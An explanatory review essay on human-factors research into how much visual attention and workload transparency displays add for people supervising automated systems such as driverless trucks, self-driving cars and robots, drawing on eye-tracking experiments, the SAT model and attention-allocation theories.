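# The visual attention cost of supervising automated systems

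## Supervising an automated system by watching it

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person, the supervisor, watches it and steps in when it errs or reaches its limits. Pilots supervise autopilots, control-room crews supervise power plants, and drivers supervise cars that steer themselves. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, foresees the same role for people overseeing ships that sail without direct human involvement. Much of the supervisor's work is looking at video, status displays, and displays that explain what the system is doing and why. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long doubted that people can do this job well. Since about 2014 they have also run experiments on whether explanatory displays add to the supervisor's mental work and, if so, whether the understanding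 they bring justifies the extra work.

In a hypothetical case, one operator remotely supervises four driverless trucks carrying supplies through a flooded district. She watches video from all four on one screen while searching an aerial map on another for bridges damaged by the flood. The trucks drive well, but occasionally one makes a mistake, such as stopping for a tarpaulin that its software has classified as a person or turning towards a road that is under water. The manufacturer offers her an additional panel that shows each truck's planned route, the reason for its current action, what the software predicts will happen next and how certain that prediction is. With the panel, she would not have to work out from the video alone why a truck has stopped. But she would have one more thing to look at, and the map already competes with the trucks for her visual attention. Human-factors researchers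 would call the map search a competing visual task, meaning anything else that a supervisor must look at while supervising.

### What the supervisor has to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial process control, gives the classic description of the job. Designers automate the parts of a task they know how to automate and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. To take over, the operator must already know the state of the process, and that knowledge takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who must act at once after a long spell of inattention has no time to do this.

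How much the supervisor has to do varies a good deal. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and sorted them by the job that the participants had:

- Approving or rejecting proposals (six experiments). The system suggests an action and the person decides. In one experiment participants played air traffic controllers and accepted or rejected advice on keeping aircraft apart; in another, airline pilots checked the alternative landing sites that a flight planner recommended.
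- Supervising with the power to intervene (five experiments). The system acts by itself and the person can take control. Licensed nuclear operators, for instance, watched automation run a plant and intervened when it was interrupted.
- Monitoring only (six experiments). The person watches and cannot, or need not, change anything. Some participants followed a robotic squad member on a video feed while looking out for threats around it; others observed the behaviour of a self-driving car.

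The truck operator could hold any of these jobs. If a truck stops at a fork and asks her to choose between two detours, she is judging a proposal. If she can take over the steering at any moment, she is supervising in the full sense. If she can only follow the convoy's progress, she is monitoring. A display of reasons suits the first job because a proposal prompts her to look and requires a decision that the reasons can inform. In the other two jobs, there may be no signal that it would be useful to look. Someone who judges proposals can accept bad advice or reject good advice, which *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* calls misuse and disuse, while someone who watches a truck drive can fail to notice that it has gone wrong.

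### Two opposite meanings of transparency

Engineers use the word "transparent" for two nearly opposite properties. A surgeon or bomb-disposal technician working through a remote-controlled robot may want to stop noticing the robot, so that she seems to handle distant objects directly. Short delays and good feedback help produce this effect, which van de Merwe and colleagues describe as "seeing-through". The experiments on supervisors concern "seeing-into", where the designer makes the automation more visible by showing the supervisor what it is doing, why, what it will do next and how sure it is. The truck operator's panel is transparent in this second sense.

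Eight of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed based their design on the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which sorts the displayed information into three levels. For a truck that has halted, Level 1 would be its current state and goal (stopped, heading for the depot). Level 2 would add the reasoning (a person is in the road). Level 3 would add the projection and its uncertainty (the road will probably clear within a minute, but the estimated probability that the object is a person is only 60%). These displays can use symbols and colors as well as text. Two of the reviewed experiments used the same simulator, which showed the robot's status with a battery symbol, an expected loss of time with a red box beside a clock, and uncertainty with a light red border.

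All 17 experiments compared less transparency with more, usually by adding information to what was already there. This is a sensible way to test whether the additions help, but supervisors who understand more usually also have more to look at. If their workload changes, the experimenter has to work out whether the content or the amount of information was responsible.

### Looking, noticing and understanding

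People see sharply in only a small part of the visual field. *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* puts it at the central 2 degrees, and *Perception and Action in Sports* describes it as about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Beyond it the image grows steadily more blurred, although the edge of vision remains sensitive to motion. To compensate, the eyes jump about three times a second. Between jumps they pause for some 200 to 300 milliseconds, and each pause is called a fixation. The viewer takes in useful detail only during fixations, because the brain largely suppresses vision while the eyes are moving. The truck operator therefore never sees her four feeds and her map in detail at the same time. She looks at a few spots each second, and while she is looking at the panel she can't see the map in detail.

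The experiments repeatedly use two measures of where a person looks. Dwell time is the total time she spends looking at an area, and the share of looking time is that total as a fraction of all her viewing time. A peripheral display is meant to avoid competing for the supervisor's gaze. It uses movement, colour or light that she can notice at the edge of her vision without looking straight at it.

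People do not always notice what they are looking at. Visual attention is the selection of part of what is in view for processing, and it usually, but not always, coincides with the point of fixation. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023), in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, discuss familiar cases in which people look and still fail to see, such as missing a motorcycle at a junction or a repeated word in a proofread email. In an experiment by Simons and Schlosser, described in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, about 58% of police trainees and a third of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard of a car during a simulated traffic stop. A long look is not a sure sign of good supervision either. Among 25 military students working on a simulated intelligence task in *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), longer and more frequent fixations on the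 critical areas were correlated with worse performance. The most likely explanation may be that people stare at what they are struggling to understand.

Making sense of what one sees takes mental capacity. Mental workload is the part of a person's limited capacity that their current tasks use. This effort is meant to produce situation awareness, which involves perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. An operator who sees that a truck has turned left has some situation awareness. She has more if she understands that the truck is avoiding a fallen tree, and still more if she foresees that the detour will lead it to a flooded road.

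Researchers measure these things in several ways, which do not always agree:

- Visual attention: an eye tracker records where the fixations fall and how long they last.
- Mental workload: the person fills in a questionnaire, most often the NASA-TLX, which rates a finished task on six scales including mental demand and effort; or the experimenter records eye movements, or performance on a secondary task.
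- Situation awareness: the experimenter stops the simulation and asks questions about it (the SAGAT method), or has people rate their own awareness (SART).

The evidence suggests that a moderate workload is better for a supervisor than the lowest possible one. According to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, performance follows an inverted U, in which moderate workload keeps people engaged and both extremes bring more errors. An overloaded supervisor has no capacity left for events that she would otherwise catch. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) found that when participants' workload in a simulated air traffic control task rose above their own average, they went on to resolve fewer of the conflicts between aircraft that the automation had missed. An underloaded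 supervisor has capacity to spare but grows bored and processes less of what is in front of her. Reducing the truck operator's workload would therefore help her only up to a point.

### Why reliable systems hide their failures

Underload gets worse as automation improves. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) restates what she calls the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its supervisors are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Bainbridge had earlier concluded from laboratory studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Plant managers tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what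 they are.

Attention drifts because each glance becomes less likely to catch a mistake as the system improves. Suppose a truck's mistake is visible on video for ten seconds before it does harm, so the operator must glance at each feed every ten seconds to be sure of catching it. If each glance takes one second, watching four feeds takes 40% of her looking time. If a truck errs once an hour, she catches one mistake for every 360 glances at its feed. If it improves to one error every hundred hours, she needs 36,000 glances per mistake, but watching the feeds still takes the same amount of time away from the map. *Transparent Automated Advice* explains that models of supervisory monitoring assume people weigh the expected value of information against the effort of getting it. On that assumption, the operator will reasonably look at the trucks less as they improve.

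*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, describes one of the first experiments to measure the effect. In a simple flight simulation, 24 adults tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while software watched four gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes, and participants had to catch those the software missed. The software's detection rate stayed at either 87.5% or 56.25% for one group and alternated between the two for the other. The group with alternating reliability soon caught more than 80% of the missed malfunctions, while detection in the constant group stayed low. Within the constant group, the rate made no significant difference. At least in this range, people monitored the software poorly because its reliability stayed the same, whether that reliability was high or low.

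*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes a larger version with 40 people, which found the same gap after about 20 minutes. But when watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This seems to conflict with Bainbridge's claim that such monitoring is humanly impossible, though the sessions lasted only 30 minutes and the malfunctions were far more frequent than failures in a mature system would be. The single-task result implies fairly directly that the map is part of the reason the truck operator will miss a truck's mistake.

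How much work the automation does also matters, even at equal reliability. Griffiths and colleagues gave 204 students one of two aids in their air traffic task. One aid only highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict, while the other resolved the conflicts automatically. Both missed six of 30 conflicts, but participants with the more powerful aid were slower to deal with the ones it missed. According to slides from a National Academies event, this kind of loss occurs because people look less at the underlying process when there is more automation, and so do not notice the failure.

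*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that the lapse in monitoring affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, several participants checked later tasks more carefully after seeing an error, but the effect appeared short-lived.

### Three views of the extra display

Endsley cites a review of aviation accidents and incidents in which two of the largest factors were poor understanding of the automation and poor transparency of its behaviour. That is a reason to offer the truck operator her panel, but researchers hold three views on whether it would reduce her workload.

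One view is that more visual information means more work, because each item on the panel takes fixations and thought away from the trucks or the map. The opposing view is that the panel saves work, because reading a reason takes less effort than guessing it. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* sets out both possibilities. A third view is that the main burden, with or without a panel, is having to keep watching a system that almost never fails. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* describes this task as stressful and increasingly difficult.

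These views differ on four questions. Do the measures of workload agree, so that more time spent looking at a panel can count as a heavier load? What does the operator gain from the panel when a truck is wrong, which is when her supervision matters most? Does it matter whether the information appears on a separate panel, on the video itself or at the edge of her vision? Should it be displayed all the time, or only when there is a reason to look?

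## The view that more to look at means more work

The argument that an added panel increases workload starts from situation awareness. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, a supervisor has to take in each new item to keep her picture of the situation up to date, which may take more effort. The argument draws on studies of how people watch instruments, some from the 1960s, long before the experiments on transparent displays.

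### Why one look is not enough

A person sees detail in only one small area at a time, so a supervisor has to look at her sources of information in turn. If nothing changed, one look at each would be enough. The faster a source changes, the sooner she has to look at it again.

The human-factors researcher John Senders turned this view into a quantitative theory. In experiments he reported in 1964, participants watched a set of dials whose pointers moved at different speeds, and had to detect when a pointer crossed a threshold. Senders reasoned from the sampling theorem from communications engineering. If the fastest fluctuation in a signal repeats W times a second, 2W evenly spaced samples a second are enough to reconstruct the signal. An observer therefore needs to look every ten seconds at a pointer whose fastest swing takes 20 seconds, and every two seconds at one whose fastest swing takes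 four seconds. If each look lasts 0.8 seconds, the slow pointer takes up 8% of the observer's looking time and the fast one 40%.

Eisma (2021), in *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction*, repeated the dial experiment with modern eye-tracking equipment and closely reproduced Senders's results. Besides speed, how much a dial stood out and how much effort it took to scan the whole set affected where participants looked. Senders had allowed for some influences other than speed. In his simplest model, the observer looks at each dial at regular intervals, but he also proposed one that accounts for what she already knows, such as that a pointer was close to the threshold when she last saw it.

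The truck operator has sources of both kinds. Video from a truck on an empty, straight road changes slowly, while video from a truck in a flooded village changes fast. The planned route, the predictions and their probabilities on the extra panel also change as the trucks move, so she cannot read it just once at the start of her shift. *Gaze-informed signatures of trust and collaboration in human-autonomy teams* describes an experiment in which people looked back at an automated teammate more often as the environment became more complex, which suggests that automated partners attract this kind of repeated checking.

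### Tasks that compete for the same resources

The psychologist Christopher Wickens proposed multiple resource theory to explain why some pairs of tasks are easier to do together than others. According to the theory, the mind has several partly separate pools of capacity. Tasks can differ in the sense they use (sight or hearing), their code (spatial or verbal) and their stage (perceiving and thinking, or responding). The theory also separates focal vision, which people use to read and recognise things, from ambient vision, which covers the edge of the visual field and helps people stay oriented. Two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same pools and when the tasks are harder. For example, most drivers can follow a radio programme but can't read a newspaper at the wheel, because reading and driving both rely on sight.

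According to this theory, the truck operator's panel should interfere with her other tasks. Searching a map for broken bridges, following a truck on video and reading a planned route drawn on the panel are all spatial tasks that need focal vision. A written reason is verbal rather than spatial, so it should interfere a little less with the map search, but she still needs focal vision to read it. If the system spoke the reason aloud, she could keep her eyes on the map, but she might miss part of a radio call.

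The competition can continue after she looks away. If the panel shows a 60% probability that an object in the road is a person, she may go back to the map while still thinking about whether that is high enough to justify the stop. Van de Merwe and colleagues explain that workload becomes a problem only when tasks compete for the same resources and together require more than the person has. The theory therefore predicts that a panel will interfere most when the supervisor already has another demanding visual task, and little when she has nothing else to look at.

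### What draws the eyes to a panel

Wickens also developed a model of where people look, known as SEEV after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its simplest form, it gives each area in view a score:

P = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

The capital letters stand for the four properties of the area and the small letters for the weight of each. The higher the score, the more likely the person is to look there next. For the truck operator's panel, the terms have the following consequences:

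- Salience (S) is how much the area stands out. If the panel flashes red whenever the software becomes less certain, it will pull her eyes away from the map, whether or not the matter is urgent.
- Effort (EF) is what it takes to look there, such as the distance the eyes and head have to move. It carries a minus sign, so she will look less often at a panel on a third screen than at one beside the video.
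- Expectancy (EX) is how often she expects to find something new, which corresponds to the speed of Senders's pointers. Predictions that update every few seconds will attract more looks than a route that changes once an hour.
- Value (V) is how much the information matters to her task. She will look more at a warning that a truck may drive into water than at its fuel consumption.

The most useful panel would show important information and keep it current, so it would score highly on both value and expectancy and draw the most looks away from everything else. The designer could reduce the number of looks by making the panel less noticeable or hard to reach, but the operator would then miss much of the information on it.

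Bao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Supervisors’ Visual Attention Allocation Modeling Using Hybrid Entropy*, argue that for supervisors who know their task, considerations such as expectancy and value matter more than salience. They tested their model with 14 students, who watched the speed indicators of four simulated subway fans for five minutes. Each excessive speed lasted only one second, and students earned more points for catching it on indicators the researchers had rated more important. The students' attention agreed well with the model, in which each indicator's share of attention is its score divided by the sum of all the scores.

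In a model of this kind, adding a source always reduces the share left for the others. If four equal indicators each receive 25% of looks, five will each receive 20%. This follows from dividing by the total, and it doesn't show whether the original four needed the looks they lost. Bao and colleagues also note that researchers who quantify the SEEV terms in different ways get very different results. The model is better at predicting whether a change will attract more looks than at predicting how many.

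### Adding up the looking time

An operator can keep up with a panel only if she has enough time to look at everything she must monitor. If she looks at a source for d seconds once every T seconds, it takes up d/T of her looking time. The shares for all her sources cannot add up to more than 1.

Suppose she looks at each of the four video feeds for 0.8 seconds every eight seconds. Each feed takes 0.8/8 = 0.10 of her time, so the four take 0.40. If the map search takes another 0.50, the total is 0.90 and she has a tenth of her time to spare. The manufacturer then adds the panel, and she reads it for 1.5 seconds every ten seconds. Reading it takes another 0.15, which brings the total to 1.05.

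She doesn't have enough time to look at everything as planned, so she has to cut something. She could reduce the map search from 0.50 to 0.45, look at each feed every 9.1 seconds instead of every 8, or read the panel every 15 seconds instead of every 10. Whichever she chooses, she will see less of something than she had planned.

The figures are invented, and they understate the demand on the operator because they leave out the time her eyes take to move between screens. They are also averages. She will most want to read the panel and watch a truck's video when that truck does something unexpected. If two trucks stop within a few seconds of each other, demand may briefly rise far above 1.05, even if the average over an hour is manageable.

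### Drivers watching a car's uncertainty

The clearest evidence that more to look at means more work comes from a driving simulator experiment. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) studied the effects of displaying how uncertain a self-driving car's system is. They divided 34 licensed drivers, with an average age of about 31, into a group with the display and a control group without it. After 30 to 40 minutes of practice, each participant spent 20 minutes in a simulated car that drove itself along a British motorway at 70 miles an hour, changing lanes and overtaking. During the drive, participants did a visual search task on a tablet fixed to the centre console, deciding whether a target was present among distractors.

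The source of uncertainty was fog, which can make a car's sensors less reliable. Visibility varied in four steps from about 90 metres to a kilometre. The display group's instrument cluster showed an animated heartbeat with a number beside it. The heartbeat sped up from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog, and the screen turned red for half a second at each increase. At the end of the drive, a vehicle was stopped ahead and another was passing on the right. Seven seconds before the car would have hit the stopped vehicle, an alert told the participant to take over.

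The display had clear benefits. In a SAGAT test of situation awareness midway through the drive, the display group answered about 68% of the questions correctly and the control group about 49%. Participants also rated their trust in the car several times, and only the display group's ratings fell as visibility got worse. When thick fog set in during the last 40 seconds before the alert, the display group spent about 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road and correspondingly less looking at the tablet. The control group did not significantly change where they looked.

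The display group then took over more safely. Their minimum time to collision averaged 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the control group, and they swerved less sharply. They did not react significantly faster, so their advantage probably came from already knowing more about the traffic when the alert sounded.

The display group spent 12% of their looking time on the heartbeat before the takeover, and they solved fewer searches than the control group at every level of visibility. In thick fog, this was partly desirable for safety, because people who had been warned of a risk were watching the road instead of a tablet. The lower search performance is harder to defend in clear air, where the heartbeat was at its slowest and gave drivers no reason for extra caution, but they had to keep checking it in case it sped up.

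Kunze and colleagues also counted how often participants glanced at the road, the instruments and the heartbeat. Each additional glance per second was associated with about 22 fewer searches solved per minute. After they adjusted for glance frequency, the display group no longer solved significantly fewer searches than the control group. This fits the view that the display interfered with the search task by making people look away from the searches. However, the analysis does not show the effect of glances at the heartbeat alone, because it also counted glances at the road and the instruments.

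Kunze and colleagues conclude that the display significantly increased workload, but in their questionnaire the groups differed significantly only in effort. The questionnaire used six scales in the style of the NASA-TLX, each from 1 to 7. The display group reported much more effort, with an average of 5.53 against 3.71, a difference too large to dismiss as chance even with six comparisons. Ratings of mental demand were close (4.88 and 4.65). In interviews, participants particularly disliked having to check the heartbeat all the time. Checking it may have been tiresome without being intellectually hard, which would explain why effort rose and mental demand did not.

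The experiment has other limits. All participants drove through the fog in the same order, with the worst fog near the end, and fog was the only source of uncertainty. A heartbeat is also a very simple display. A panel that displayed four trucks' reasons in words would take longer to read, although its operator might not need to check it as often.

The same research group had earlier made a similar complaint about dashboard displays. In *Evaluation of variables for the communication of uncertainties using peripheral awareness displays* (2018), Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues objected that drivers had to monitor these displays regularly to notice changes, which interfered with other tasks, and tested peripheral displays instead. Kunze added in a doctoral thesis on the subject that drivers busy with something else would probably miss changes on a display that needed their direct gaze. A supervisor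 can therefore lose time by checking a visual panel often or miss information by checking it too rarely.

### Longer looks at a robot's display

In a second set of experiments, extra information changed how people looked at the display. The autonomous squad member is a simulated robot that carries supplies for a group of soldiers and finds its own way to a meeting point. In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) had 60 participants monitor the robot's display while they also watched a virtual environment for threats.

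In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018), every participant used all four versions of the display. The simplest covered Level 1 of the SAT model. The second added the main motive behind the robot's current action, such as saving time, and the third added its predicted arrival time and use of resources. The fourth added auras around some symbols to mark uncertain information.

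Selkowitz and colleagues found more of what they call cognitive processing with the fuller displays. In their review of 17 experiments, which includes this one, van de Merwe and colleagues report that eye fixations on the display became longer as the designers added motives, predictions and uncertainty. They count this as one of the few increases in mental workload among the experiments. On the view that more to look at means more work, this happened because each new symbol gave participants something else to read and interpret, and they were not looking for threats while they did so.

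The extra time came with some benefit. Chen and colleagues report that participants understood the robot's reasons better, and predicted its next actions better, when the display included predictions than when it stopped at motives. The effects on understanding were modest; the display accounted for about 6% of the variation in scores. Any time participants spent on the auras brought no further measurable improvement in situation awareness.

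Extra information can also slow people down. Chen and colleagues cite work by Helldin and colleagues in which people classified targets with the help of an automated system. Information about the accuracy of the sensors and the uncertainty of the results led to more correct classifications, but participants took longer to decide and had a higher workload. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, in which an automated agent recommended plans, added information improved performance without slowing decisions or increasing workload. How much such information slows people down or adds to their workload therefore seems to depend at least partly on the task and the display.

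### Whether longer looks are a cost

A designer who favours the panel can accept these measurements and still deny that they show a burden. Participants in the squad member experiment may have looked at the display for longer because it contained something worth thinking about and they had the spare capacity to think about it. They did not report a higher workload with the fuller displays, and neither did participants in an earlier squad member experiment by Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*. A longer fixation can also reflect interest rather than difficulty.

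The other evidence from van de Merwe and colleagues also counts against the view that added information always adds work. Only two of the studies they collected found an increase in workload. One was the squad member experiment with the longer fixations. In the other, participants supervised a robot finding its way through a maze, and the increase came mainly from the physical demand scale of the NASA-TLX. The researchers suggested that participants had experienced the extra reading as physical work, which is possible but rather speculative. Another experiment that measured fixations found that transparency had no effect on them.

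In a static task modelled on air traffic control in Eisma's thesis, some participants had an additional diagram to help them find aircraft in conflict. They spent much of the time looking at it and looked less at other relevant parts of the screen. But they rated the task as easier and detected more conflicts than participants without it, with about as many false alarms. They may no longer have needed the looks they gave up, because the diagram saved them some checks. The looking-time calculation for the truck operator assumed that her other sources would need as many looks as before, and this result shows that the assumption can be wrong.

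Even if the assumption holds, a total above 1 does not necessarily mean she will miss a truck's mistake. If mistakes stay visible for ten seconds, as in the earlier example, she can make time for the panel by looking at each feed every 9.1 seconds instead of every eight. She will still see every mistake in time, but she will have used up the slack in her original schedule.

The reply is that supervisors do not always have spare time. Suppose the flood spreads and the map search now takes 0.60 of her time. Without the panel, she can just manage, because the four feeds take the other 0.40. If she keeps reading the panel without neglecting the map, she has only 0.25 left for the feeds and can look at each one only every 12.8 seconds. Each feed then goes unwatched for 12 seconds between looks, so she can miss a mistake that lasts ten seconds. If such mistakes occur at random moments, she will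 miss about 16% of them. The panel is the same as before, but it now causes failures because the map search takes up the spare time in which she used to read it.

Kunze and colleagues may have found a loss that other researchers did not because their tablet task always had another search to do, so every second spent on the heartbeat display left participants time for fewer searches. Both groups also rated mental demand and time pressure above the level the researchers considered optimal, even without the display. Someone watching for threats may have quiet moments to read about a robot without missing anything. In another squad member experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, more transparency made little difference to how accurately participants detected targets around them. The truck operator's map search is more like the tablet task, because there is always more map to search.

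More direct support comes from a simulation, described by Chen and colleagues, in which people guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while a planning system called RoboLeader recommended route changes. The researchers designed the scenarios to produce a high workload, with seven windows on the screen, including four camera feeds, a map and two for messages. They varied how much of its reasoning RoboLeader gave. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) concluded from eye movements and performance that participants who received no reasoning were probably complacent, while those who received the most were more likely overwhelmed by the amount or type of information and had difficulty using it to make decisions.

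Wright and colleagues inferred this feeling of overload from behaviour and could not tell whether the amount or the type of information caused it. A better test of the reply would keep the display the same and make the competing visual task harder in steps. Kunze and colleagues used one search task throughout, so attributing their result to a lack of spare time requires comparing their drivers with people who did different tasks with different displays. That comparison favours the reply, but differences between the displays could partly explain the outcome.

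## The view that showing the system's reasoning saves work

The looking-time calculation counted reading the panel as an addition to everything else the truck operator does, but without the panel she would still have to work out from video what each truck is doing and why.

Suppose the second truck slows at a junction and turns off the main road. The video shows the turn but not the reason. The truck may be avoiding water outside the camera's view, have lost track of its position, or have a fault. To work out which, she watches the feed for longer, compares it with the map and tries to recall where the truck was going. If she still can't tell, she has to remember the question while she goes back to looking for damaged bridges, and she soon checks the truck again. With four trucks, she may have several such questions at once. If the panel displayed "main road flooded, taking detour", she wouldn't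 have to guess the reason or remember the question, and she could skip most of the extra checks.

In their review, Van de Merwe and colleagues note that people have fewer items to keep in working memory, the small store for what they are thinking about at the moment, when they can see information directly. They also cite research suggesting that a system is easier to supervise when it processes information much as its operator would, because the operator spends less effort working out what it is doing. These points are consistent with multiple resource theory, since guessing why a truck turned also takes up spatial and verbal capacity and so competes with the map search, even though it adds nothing to the screen.

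### What each level of the SAT model saves

Many designers who want to provide this kind of help start from the SAT model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, traces the model to three sources. The first is the theory of situation awareness, and the second is a framework from artificial intelligence that describes a program by its beliefs about the world, its goals and the plans it has committed to. The third is the view, from research on trust in automation, that people need to know a system's purpose, how it works and how well it performs.

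For the truck that has turned off the main road, the three levels might contain the following:

- Level 1, the current state, goals and plans: truck 2 is on School Road at 15 km/h, heading for the depot by a new route. Without this, the operator has to judge the speed from the video and match the view to the map.
- Level 2, the reasoning, including the conditions that help or constrain the truck: the main road is under water at the underpass, and School Road is the shortest dry route. Without this, she has to guess.
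- Level 3, the projected outcome and its uncertainty: the truck will rejoin the main road in nine minutes, with a 25% chance that School Road is also blocked. Without this, she has to work out for herself where the detour leads.

The levels describe what the display shows, which may differ from what the operator knows. She may read a Level 3 projection without understanding it, or foresee the blocked road from the map without a projection. The model also doesn't specify how to design the display, and researchers have represented the levels differently. In an early version of the squad member experiment, described in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) represented Level 2 by marking areas of terrain that would help or hinder the robot. In a series of Australian experiments on choosing unmanned vehicles, the simplest display, roughly equivalent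 to Level 1, already showed how much weight the software gave each criterion, which other designers might have counted as reasoning. A result for "Level 2" in one experiment may therefore not apply to another.

Some items are also more likely to save work than others. If the display gives the system's reason, the operator doesn't have to guess it. A 25% chance of a blocked road may not save her any work, because she might never have tried to estimate it, and now she has to decide what to do about it. This could help explain the results of the five early experiments that Bhaskara reviewed. Showing reasoning generally improved performance, but in some experiments further information made it worse. In the only experiment that measured situation awareness, showing reasons and predictions improved it, but the improvement disappeared when the display also included uncertainty.

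### When the panel pays for itself

The looking-time calculation can show how much the panel would have to save. Without it, looking at each of the four feeds for 0.8 seconds every eight seconds took 0.40 of the operator's time. Reading the panel takes 0.15. If the panel allows her to look at each feed only once every T seconds, the feeds take 3.2/T, and she breaks even when

3.2/T + 0.15 = 0.40

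This gives T = 12.8 seconds. If she can safely leave each feed for longer than that, the panel saves her looking time.

Whether she can do so safely depends on the kind of mistake. A mistake that stays visible on video for ten seconds can begin and end between two looks 12.8 seconds apart, so the panel has to reveal some mistakes earlier than the video does. It can do this for a bad plan. If a truck is going to turn onto a flooded road in a minute, the planned route shows the error for the whole minute, and the operator can catch it the next time she reads the panel. But if the software has mistaken a tarpaulin for a person, the panel will show a person in the road. She has to look at the video to discover the mistake, and the panel gives her no reason to look.

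She might also look at the feeds just as often but for less time, because she knows what to expect. If each look lasts d seconds and she still looks at each feed every eight seconds, the panel adds nothing to her total looking time when 4d/8 + 0.15 = 0.40, or d = 0.5 seconds. Shortening her looks from 0.8 to 0.5 seconds would not leave any feed unwatched for much longer. Half a second allows about two fixations, which may be enough to confirm that a truck is where she expected it to be, but probably not to notice something unusual.

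The original schedule also left out the time she spends on puzzles such as the unexplained turn. Suppose each puzzle takes 20 seconds of extra looking, and the panel would save all of it. Reading the panel at the usual rate then saves time overall if puzzles arise more often than once every 133 seconds (20/0.15). If the trucks puzzle her only once an hour, the panel saves about half a percent of her looking time but takes up 15%. The panel therefore becomes harder to justify on these grounds alone as the trucks drive better.

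These calculations cover only where she is looking. If reading a reason is much easier than guessing one, the panel could take more of her looking time and still reduce her mental work, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### What 17 experiments found about workload

Van de Merwe and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed experiments published between the start of 2000 and 5 January 2021. They found 1,575 different articles, read 59 in full and kept 17, the oldest from 2014. Two of the 17 found a higher workload, and one measured workload with two questionnaires but did not report the results. The others that measured workload found either no change or a reduction.

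The results varied with the participants' job. Among people who approved or rejected proposals, no experiment found a change in workload, whether the researchers used questionnaires, a secondary task or eye tracking. Among supervisors who could intervene, workload tended to fall, and licensed nuclear operators reported a lower workload in two of the three experiments in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. For people who only monitored, the evidence was too mixed to show a pattern. In one of the monitoring experiments, participants worked beside an automated wingman, an aircraft that countered missile threats for them, and their workload was lower when it communicated that it intended to support them and correct their errors. They may have felt relieved to have help, which is a different benefit from understanding the wingman's reasoning.

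The closest match to the truck operator comes from two papers on supervising unmanned aircraft. Participants monitored the aircraft, steered them away from hazards and marked items of interest at a target area. In the more transparent versions, the display showed the aircraft's past, present and projected flight paths, or a message listed which parts of the flying the aircraft could manage and which the participant had to take over. Participants with this information reported a lower workload on the NASA-TLX and better situation awareness. There was also some evidence that they began evasive manoeuvres sooner and found more of the items. These results fit the work-saving view, in a task that included a visual search. But the search took place at the target area, so it may not have competed with supervision throughout the flight, as the map search does.

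Van de Merwe and colleagues acknowledge limits to their review. In 12 of the 17 experiments, the participants were not experts in the job, and most were students or local residents. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Statistical reporting varied so much between experiments that the reviewers could not calculate an average effect. They compared the direction of the results instead, which gives a small experiment as much weight as a large one.

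### Choosing between plans

Much of the evidence comes from people judging a system's proposals. In the experiment described in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues had participants direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, the software recommended one plan and offered a second as an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight missions at each level, the recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as what the commander intended, so someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time.

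Performance and perceived usability improved as transparency increased. According to Bhaskara, trust rose only when the display included information about uncertainty. Neither the participants' ratings nor the objective measures showed higher workload, and participants did not take longer to respond. Mercado and colleagues contrasted these results with earlier research in which better performance came with more work and slower responses.

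Better performance in such a task can mean accepting more good plans, rejecting more bad ones, or both. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that three experiments in their sample found such improvements, three found no difference, and none found that performance got worse. Later experiments, however, cast doubt on whether people get better at rejecting bad advice. Mercado's participants saw only three wrong recommendations at each level, so each person's rate of correct rejection is a rough measure.

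The Australian experiments on unmanned vehicles suggest how a display can save work. Participants choose one of two vehicles for a mission by comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicles. Rain and other conditions along the route change these scores. With the simpler display, participants have to find the relevant conditions on a map and adjust the scores themselves. The fuller display adds bar graphs of the adjusted scores and symbols for the conditions the software took into account, so participants have less arithmetic to do, although they have more to look at.

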